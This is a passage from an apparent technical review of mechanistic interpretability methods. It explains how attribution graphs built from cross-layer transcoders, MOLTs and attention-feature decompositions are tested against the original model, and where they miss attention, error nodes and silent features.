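*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons by their causes and effects. The researchers measure how much of each neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. Two neurons count as similar only if both sets of numbers match, which separates neurons that respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions. With 64 groups, Arora and colleagues found almost no pairs with entirely opposite effects in the same group, compared with 10.3% under k-means, a standard clustering method.

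On the Dallas question, the researchers switched off one group at a time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Most groups had little effect on the answer. Switching off the group for Dallas and Texas lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, and switching off a group that promotes the first tokens of capital names made the model answer "Texas" instead. These effects match the labels, but they still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

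They also compared descriptions written by a language model with those written by a human expert. A second model predicted each group's behaviour from its description, and they measured how well the predictions correlated with the real values. Descriptions of what activates a group had an average correlation of about 0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert. Descriptions of a group's effect on the output averaged 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for the expert. The model had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate 20 descriptions per group and kept the one that scored best.

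Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini describes each feature, mostly from text that activates it, and then sorts the descriptions into groups. They compared these groups with human-made ones in 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using two tests. In one, a language model had to pick the group's real member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group. The table shows the results when GPT-5 mini sorted only the 50 most influential features, which made its groups about as large as the human ones.

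| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups by comparing the same kind of descriptions. The two methods were about equal on the text test, which depends less directly on those descriptions. Both tests measure whether a group has a clear common theme, which doesn't establish that its features work together in the model.

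The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised the probability. The method cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with roughly 585 features. At those prices, researchers can search many graphs for surprising behaviour. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs, used another model to select ten for human review, and judged two interesting. In one, features related to rivers were active before Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentioned water.

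The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. It doesn't use the edges between features, or the features' layers and token positions. It also relies mainly on examples of activating text, the same kind of evidence that led Ameisen and colleagues to mistake a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents the sum.

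## Testing whether a graph matches the model's own mechanism

Even a correctly labelled graph describes only the local replacement model, and the original model may reach the same output by different steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse that researchers study in place of a human. Findings about the replacement model apply to the original only to the extent that the two models are alike.

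Olah admits that in 2024 he underappreciated how radical the switch to transcoders was. He now distinguishes two problems with learned features. A dictionary may represent one mechanism with many narrow features, which makes its account harder to read, though it can still be true. He considers it more serious when the features use different steps from the model, because the account is then wrong. In his absolute-value example, whether the false feature formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Ordinary training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences.

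### Changing a feature in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing a feature and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. Because the original model has no CLT features, they change a feature by altering what it contributes to the model's MLP outputs, and they measure a later feature by applying its encoder vector to the model's residual stream.

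Because a CLT feature writes to several layers, it's easy to count its effect twice. Suppose layer 1 adds 2 to a number that starts at 0, and layer 2 adds half of the current value, so the number ends at 3. A CLT might describe this with a single feature that writes 2 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2. To switch the feature off, a researcher could subtract 2 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2 as the model runs. But after the first subtraction the number is 0, so layer 2 adds nothing, and the second subtraction takes it to −1.

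Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and change the feature's contribution to the recorded MLP outputs in that range.
3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, so that they can't react to the change.
4. Run the later layers normally, but keep the recorded attention patterns.

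With both layers in the range, the recorded outputs of 2 and 1 become 0 and 0, and the number correctly ends at 0.

Iterative patching is an alternative that recomputes the CLT features inside the range after each change. It captures the reactions that constrained patching blocks, but only as the CLT represents them, and each round of encoding and decoding adds error. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking the links in a graph.

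### Which effects are real tests

Suppose a graph contains a chain in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. A reads the residual stream at layer 1, B at layer 3, and C at layer 5. A supplies 3 of B's pre-activation of 4, and the edge from B to C has a weight of 2. A researcher switches A off by patching layers 1 and 2.

B now falls from 4 to 1. This is almost guaranteed, because the researcher has removed A's decoder vectors from the stream that B's encoder reads, and the edge was calculated from those same vectors. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free".

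The real test is how C changes. B has lost three quarters of its activation, so its contribution to C should fall from 2 to 0.5. In the original model, the MLP layers between B and C have to produce that change, and they may not work the way B represents. C could fall by much more than 1.5, or not at all. Previously inactive parts of the model could also become active and compensate for the loss.

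Extending the patch to layer 4 would spoil this test. It would hold the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4 constant, so the fall in B could no longer affect C.

Ameisen and colleagues found several of the downstream effects they expected. For the acronym "NDAG", features for "Digital" and "Analytics" feed features for saying each word's first letter, which feed features for saying "DA". Suppressing the features for either word weakened both the first-letter features and the "DA" features. When the model had to name Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing the features for Jordan or for "sport" strongly reduced the score for "basketball". Suppressing either group had a smaller effect on the other group, which fits the graph's two parallel paths.

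These experiments can't test where the model attends, because the attention patterns are fixed in both the graph and the intervention.

### How hard to push, and at which layer

Switching features off often changes the output too little to be useful, so Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply a feature's activation by −1 or a more negative number. If a feature has an activation of 4, switching it off changes the activation by 4, multiplying by −1 changes it by 8, and multiplying by −5 changes it by 24.

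In the acronym example, multiplying the "say _A" supernode by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. That supernode contained one feature, while "say D_" contained six. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they need such strong changes because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the expected roles.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports the same problem in other CLTs, where removing a single feature usually has no effect at all. On average, only about 185 features for Gemma 2 2B and 255 for Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed alone. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which is also a reason to intervene on whole supernodes.

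Large interventions are weaker evidence about the model's normal behaviour. A CLT feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so multiplying it by −5 puts the model in a state it might never reach on its own. If the answer changes, the model is sensitive to the feature's direction, but the feature's normal activation may have been too small to matter.

Researchers also have to choose the layer where the patch ends. The "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and later. The patch misses some of the "Analytics" features' output if it ends too early, and blocks the features that should respond if it ends too late. As the end layer moves later, the effect on the answer should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink after it.

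Ameisen and colleagues usually try several end layers for the patch and report the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for testing whether a link exists, since a badly placed patch could hide it. But the largest of several measurements overstates the typical effect, so it is poor evidence of the link's strength. A fair control would test random features at the same end layers and also report the largest effect.

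Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the scores researchers use to judge whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. They found that apparently minor differences in how researchers remove the rest of the model can change the scores considerably.

### Measuring agreement over many features

Case studies test the links that researchers find interesting. To test graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. A feature's total influence on the output predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation alone.

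They also removed each feature, measured the fraction by which later features' activations changed, and compared those changes with its influence on them in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.72. Because this measure compares only rankings, a graph can score well by identifying the larger effects and still be wrong about their size.

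The patches in this test covered the removed feature's own layer and the next two. Features that read the residual stream within or just after that range could change only through direct effects, which are nearly guaranteed to match. The figure of 0.72 combines these easy cases with features in later layers, where the comparison is a real test.

*DifFRACT* ran a similar test on image generators with per-layer transcoders. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 most influential features, removed each one from the original model at one position, and measured the effect on the other 29. All later layers, including attention, ran normally, so their outputs could change in response. For FLUX.1[schnell], the mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for those that explain text features. The medians were 0.64 for a related model and 0.57 for a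 model with a different design.

The ordinary linear correlations for FLUX.1[schnell] were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74, but they depend mostly on a few very influential pairs, which the graphs predicted well. Among weaker pairs, features with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their real effect. A graph's strongest links are therefore much more trustworthy than its ranking of the weaker ones.

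In their most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared how the whole residual stream changed in each. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the original model's residual stream changes by (1, 0) and the replacement's changes by (0.8, 0.6), the two changes have the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a squared error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Results varied with the layer and the kind of change, and similarity was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for the largest CLT.

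Over later layers, the disagreement grew as the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalization causes the errors in size. In the original model, the normalization denominators grow with a disturbance and so limit its size, but in the local replacement model they stay the same.

The largest CLTs were slightly less accurate than smaller ones on the direction of changes, and their errors in size were worse, even though they had lower reconstruction error and more interpretable features. PLTs had broadly similar accuracy in direction. Their squared error was lower than the CLTs' one layer after the change, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

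The successful case studies are a less demanding test of the graph, which would explain why they seem to conflict with these results. In the case studies, researchers typically make a large change to a whole group of features and check whether other groups become more or less active. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse" and say that a good graph should predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

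### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

A language model's true mechanism is unknown, so these tests can't directly show what a CLT gets wrong. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a tiny network whose mechanism they had chosen themselves. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and calculates

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons, which detect the two kinds of difference in each pair:

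e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, i = 1 − 1 = 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLT for the second layer read the results of the first layer, as the real neuron does. But the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features read the four inputs directly and wrote the final answer to the second layer's output. The CLT had learned a lookup table that didn't use the XOR results to produce the answer.

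A simplified version of this shortcut makes the error easy to see. Keep features for e, f, g and h, and add this feature to the first layer:

t = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This feature equals 1 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0 for the other 15 combinations. Three similar features, with the signs reversed for one or both pairs, cover the other inputs for which the answer is true. If all four features write to the second layer's output, they reproduce i exactly on the training data. The table compares the real network with this shortcut.

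| Inputs a, b, c, d | e + f + g + h | Real answer i | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, with e removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows come from the training data, where the real network and the shortcut always agree. Removing e breaks the network's answer but doesn't affect the shortcut, since t never reads e. The last row uses an input of 2, which never occurs in training, and the two disagree again.

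Some readers cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as in the last row. Lange replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and a description of how one works would still be false for the other.

### Why the penalty allows the shortcut

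The CLT's training loss does not favor the real circuit over the simplified shortcut. In both, an average of one of the four XOR features is active per input. The real circuit adds a second-layer neuron that is active on 4 of the 16 inputs, while the shortcut adds four features that are each active on one input, so either addition raises the average by 0.25. Both therefore average 1.25 active features per input, with no reconstruction error.

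In larger models, the sparsity penalty can favour a shortcut over the model's own mechanism. Merging repeated features lowers a CLT's penalty, but so can skipping a real step, because an active feature can write to another layer with little added penalty. In a TopK CLT, the extra decoder vector doesn't count towards the limit on active features.

The toy experiment doesn't show that the shortcut is always sparser. The CLT Lange and colleagues examined most closely had about two active features per input, more than the 1.25 the real circuit needs. Training can evidently produce an unfaithful solution even when a sparser faithful one exists. A lookup table also needs a feature for each combination of inputs, which is easy with 16 inputs but may be impossible for many of a language model's calculations.

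### Signs of the same problem in language models

Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of these shortcuts in language models. They trained a CLT and PLTs, with 10,000 features per layer, on GPT-2 small. The CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. They also traced graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With a CLT, nearly all the direct positive contributions to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas with PLTs the contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

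This would happen if CLTs skip steps, but also if they work as intended. A CLT should replace a chain of repeated features with one early feature that writes to many layers, as in the Copenhagen example. Counting the active features in each layer can't distinguish this harmless merging from the loss of a real step.

Given the text of the MIT software licence up to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts the next word, "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features together produced this answer. One promoted words related to selling, and the other promoted present-tense verbs. This suggests the model combines a general grammatical rule with some memorized knowledge of the licence.

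The present-tense features were active in the licence and in 11 of 20 other prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, but in none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying the features by −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". The same change shifted verbs to their "-ing" forms in a licence the researchers had invented.

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph. The graph linked the answer mainly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader would conclude that the model had simply memorized the text. The steering experiments are good evidence that the grammatical features affect the original model, so the CLT graph seems to have missed something real. But this is one example, and nobody knows the model's complete mechanism. The researchers accept that a CLT graph could correctly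 show memorization where a PLT graph shows intermediate steps that the model doesn't use.

CLT features that don't resemble single neurons tend to write mostly to later layers, which may be indirect evidence of the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 between a feature's resemblance to a neuron and its use of later layers. The paper suggests that the links to later layers are unfaithful, but calls this preliminary. A feature could also look unlike any single neuron because it correctly combines many of them.

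Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. Jakob Hansen tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3. He saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers, and the penalty was harder to tune. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. This wouldn't prevent shortcuts within those five layers, and Lange and colleagues hadn't tested it.

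### Replacing features with transforms

Anthropic's researchers have also tried changing the basic unit of the replacement model. In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argued in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders "shatter" a calculation into too many small pieces. Their example was addition, where a transcoder needs separate lookup features for cases such as 6 + 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so a few simple operations could handle many sums.

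Their alternative, called a MOLT, predicts an MLP layer's output as

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The function φ sets how active transform t is, much as a transcoder's encoder does for a feature. But a transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, whereas a transform multiplies the whole input by the matrix UₜVₜ, so its output can point in different directions for different inputs. For example, a transform that swaps two numbers turns (3, 1) into (1, 3) and (2, 5) into (5, 2). A single transcoder feature couldn't write both outputs, because they aren't multiples of the same vector.

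Each matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can write to, is kept low to limit the number of weights. The best results came from combining a few matrices of rank 512 with increasing numbers of matrices at lower ranks, down to 32.

In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error for a given number of active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. This comparison favors MOLTs because it counts a transform of rank 512 as one active unit, the same as a transcoder feature that writes in one direction, even though a person would have much more to understand about the transform.

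MOLTs also matched the MLP layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did in the 18-layer model. Five active transforms of rank 32 can respond to small changes in about 160 directions of the input, compared with at most five for five transcoder features. Transcoders became less faithful by this measure as they grew, while MOLTs were more stable. The transcoders' decline agrees with the slight decline Ameisen and colleagues found in larger CLTs, though their test covered the whole replacement model rather than a single layer.

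MOLTs make the graph more complicated. A transform has no fixed output direction that a researcher can label, so MOLTs need a separate set of features, such as those of an SAE, to describe their inputs and outputs. The graph then shows which transforms carried each link between features. Some made sense, but many links passed through transforms that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues present the method as unfinished.

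Oldfield et al. (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, independently developed a similar method. Their transforms have full rank but share many of their weights. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, the method was significantly more accurate than transcoders at the same sparsity.

### Graphs as sources of hypotheses

Researchers who use attribution graphs can accept most of this criticism. Ameisen and colleagues use graphs to find specific hypotheses among millions of possible links, then test those hypotheses by intervention. They never claimed that a graph proves anything about the original model. On this view, a graph with many errors is still useful if enough of the hypotheses drawn from it are right.

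Many interventions have had the effects the graph predicted. Those on addition mostly matched it, and replacing Texas features with California features made Claude answer "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the features in that swap belong to the transcoder, but the changed answer comes from the original model. An unfaithful replacement model wouldn't easily produce such a specific success by accident.

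Researchers can also set the standard of proof before they look at a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Hanna and Ameisen did this in their study of planning. They required that a model represent a planned word before writing it, and that this representation causally affect what the model writes. A graph can suggest where to look for such a representation, but only an intervention can show that it has this effect.

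Graphs also help researchers choose which features to change. *DifFRACT* used them to study why image models give objects their usual colours even when the prompt asks for another. With the same number of interventions, features chosen from a graph corrected the colour more often than the single target feature did. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. The judges didn't know which method had produced each image. The researchers kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded.

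Another check is whether these methods recover mechanisms that are already known. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied CLTs to how GPT-2 chooses a later year, which earlier research had explained. Goodfire concluded that CLTs can find interesting structure with limited human guidance, but saw hints that they divide the mechanism up differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found transcoder features that closely match 28 neurons other researchers had linked to addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

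However, a successful intervention supports only the claim it tests. Suppose a researcher studying the Boolean network with the unfaithful CLT changes a from 1 to −1 when the other inputs are −1, 1 and −1. The answer changes from true to false, as the CLT predicts, because a affects the answer. The experiment can't reveal that the effect passes through e. To find this missing step, the researcher has to change what the first layer passes to the second, but nothing in the CLT's graph suggests doing so.

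## Recognising what attribution graphs leave out

Researchers can only use interventions to test steps they have thought of, and some steps never appear in an attribution graph. The graph covers one prompt, holds the attention patterns fixed and includes only active features. It can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another, what an error node contains, which inactive features mattered, or which links would hold on other prompts.

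### Where the model looked, but not why

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier name connect directly to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. These links are plausible but explain very little, because they don't show why the model picked out that word from all the others.

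Earlier research on small models had already explained this behaviour, which researchers call induction. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". A later head, the induction head, attends to the position after an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token there. In Anthropic's July 2025 research update, Olah describes each head as a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it copies. An attribution graph traces only the OV circuits, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method may be a step backwards on this prompt.

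The omission matters more when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude answers B. The graph attributes this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers searched further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial.

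One warning sign that an attribution graph has left something out is an edge that runs from an earlier copy of the answer directly to the output, with no feature that explains why the model chose that copy. Another is an obviously relevant word with almost no influence. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, "National" barely affects the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

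This gap comes largely from the new design, which freezes attention patterns to keep the links between features linear. When researchers switch off an SAE feature in the original model, they can let attention patterns change, so the measured effect includes any change in attention. But that measurement alone doesn't show that the effect passed through attention. Freezing remains standard in transcoder graphs, including those of Hanna and Ameisen, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still listed attention as a limitation in September 2026.

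### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing QK circuits to attribution graphs. A head gives each earlier position a score, which depends on the residual vector x at the current position (the query) and the vector y at the earlier one (the key):

score = xᵀ W y

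The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. An SAE can write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

where aᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and decoder vector of a query-side feature, and aⱼ and dⱼ are those of a key-side feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar formula and points out that the part in brackets comes only from the weights. The activations determine how much each pair matters on a particular prompt.

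Suppose a query-side feature for multiple-choice questions has an activation of 2, a key-side feature for correct answers has an activation of 3, and their weight is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the query-side bias has a weight of 0.4 with the same key-side feature, it adds another 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The head would then generally tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the question is multiple-choice. Kamath and colleagues found this combination in the World War II example.

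A graph also needs to show which heads carried each edge. Kamath and colleagues call a head's share of an edge its head loading. For source feature s and target feature t in adjacent layers, the loading of head h is

aₛ aₜ (dₜ · Mₕ dₛ) × Pₕ

where Mₕ is the head's fixed linear map and Pₕ is the attention it pays from the target's position to the source's. A researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings on an interesting edge, then reads the feature pairs behind their scores.

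### What the feature pairs revealed

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical aunt names instead. They had to suppress the features for roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

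They also found how information about "Aunt" reached the position of "Sally". Query-side features for first names matched key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", which is a more specific rule than attending to the previous token.

On the World War II question, the heads that carry information about option B respond to "correct answer" features on the key side, which confirmed part of an earlier guess. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they report that the results supported the mechanism.

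The method can also be used to correct a plausible guess. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected Claude to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, activating features for plausible properties, and another set does so when they don't, activating features for statements that don't fit.

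A transcoder graph would have been particularly misleading here. The features on "banana" that fed these two responses differed somewhat between the prompts, but those differences didn't explain the different answers. The prompts differed clearly in which heads carried the edges. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the first set of heads to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model works out the sum first.

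These are studies of individual prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect a head to have the same role everywhere. They call their conclusions about the checking heads preliminary.

### What the method costs and still misses

To measure head loadings, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. An edge between two distant transcoder features can pass through any sequence of heads in the layers between them. If each layer has ten heads and can also be skipped, five layers allow 11⁵ = 161,051 sequences, before counting the possible positions in between. With SAE features at every layer, each edge passes through at most one head at a time.

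With this approach, edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt under study. Transcoders had solved that problem. Kamath and colleagues considered two alternatives that add attention features to the graph, but both accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the results. Their graphs therefore explain attention better but lose the linear MLP edges that had made transcoders attractive.

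The number of feature pairs is also large. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for a single head. Kamath and colleagues rank the pairs by size and examine the largest, which works when a few pairs dominate.

A score also doesn't fully explain where a head attends. The head passes all its scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, so the positions compete for attention. If the correct answer has a score of 4.5 and its only competitor has a score of 0.5, the correct answer receives about 98% of the attention. If the competitor's score rises to 6.5, this falls to 12%, although the correct answer's own score and feature pairs haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to look for important competitors by hand.

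The examples in "Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions" leave out the effect of word order, which would matter if a text mentioned several aunts. In the World War II example, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the paper couldn't trace in detail how the "correct answer" features arose.

### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention layers with interpretable parts, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. Before the July method, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to train a wide attention layer with many simple heads, as described in *Progress on Attention*. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't overcome problems with training.

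Multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, were more successful. When each feature was restricted to one head, two to four times as many features usually had to be active to reach the same error. This is moderate evidence for attention superposition, in which a model spreads one kind of attention over several heads. But multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns form.

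*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole attention layer with a sparse one called Lorsa. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)* describes Lorsa as having its own query-key heads, and output-value heads that each read one direction and write one direction, much like a transcoder feature. He, Wang and colleagues combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model. They recovered a clear induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

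*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that builds such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model. The OpenMOSS team calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. Selecting an attention node brings up the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, so a reader can use the graph to investigate why the model attended to a particular position (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*). The announcement doesn't report how closely these graphs match the model, and replacing more of the model adds another source of reconstruction error.

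Another option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The researchers then trained CLTs on both the sparse model and the ordinary one. To account for 90% of an average edge, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graph explains the retrained model, which may not reach its answers in the same way as the original.

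Researchers are also studying attention without replacing it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) searches for small, readable subspaces in which queries and keys match, and attributes attention scores to those subspaces. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

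### When the trail ends in error nodes

Any path traced back to an error node stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled request for malware, error nodes on the scrambled words hid what had activated the refusal features. The graph therefore can't show whether Claude worked out what the request meant or reacted to the odd spelling.

A reader can spot this problem by tracing the main features back toward the prompt and checking whether error nodes supply most of their input. It's best to check before pruning, since pruning can remove error nodes, and to take particular care with unusual text.

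The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. A low score is a quick warning that the graph for a particular prompt leaves a lot out, but comparing scores between dictionaries can be misleading. When Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of CLT on the same 100 prompts, the JumpReLU version had the second-highest replacement score even though it left the most variance unexplained. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for their own version, because more active features create more routes for influence that avoid error nodes.

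Error nodes don't capture mistakes in how features are labelled. Ameisen and colleagues say their feature labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when the features are active. A graph can have a high replacement score and still mislead readers if its nodes are mislabelled.

SAE-based circuits share this gap in full, since their error terms are just as hard to interpret.

### Features that matter because they are silent

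A feature can influence an answer by staying off. Claude has "can't answer" features that lead it to say it can't answer a question. Features for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress these. If the familiar-name features are active by mistake, Claude may invent an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. The explanation then depends on a "can't answer" feature that doesn't appear in the graph because it is off.

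Suppose a question contributes 3 to a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name contributes −5. The total is −2, so the feature is inactive, and the graph omits both its node and the −5 edge that kept it off. An unfamiliar name contributes nothing, so the total is 3 and the active feature appears in the graph.

A single graph gives no clear sign that inactive features are missing from it. A reader should suspect this gap whenever the question is why the model didn't do something, such as refuse or express doubt. Adding every inactive feature isn't practical, because only about one feature in 128,000 is active on an average token in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

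Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, one naming Michael Jordan and the other an invented person, "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair and found the "can't answer" features among them. They could then add these features to the graph for Michael Jordan and see what had suppressed them.

The comparison works only if a researcher already suspects what kind of change would matter. Someone who compared Michael Jordan with another famous athlete would probably see no "can't answer" features in either case. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, in which researchers remove one active feature at a time and record which inactive features become active. In the example, removing the familiar-name feature raises the total from −2 to 3, so the test succeeds. But if two such features each contributed −4,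 the total would be −5. Removing either one would raise it only to −1, so the test would miss both.

Silent features can matter in any sparse dictionary, so SAE-based circuits can have the same gap. The gap is smaller when researchers build a circuit from contrasting inputs, as Marks and colleagues did, because the circuit can include a feature that is silent on only one of them. Graphs of a single prompt lack this advantage unless researchers add a comparison.

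### Links that hold on every prompt

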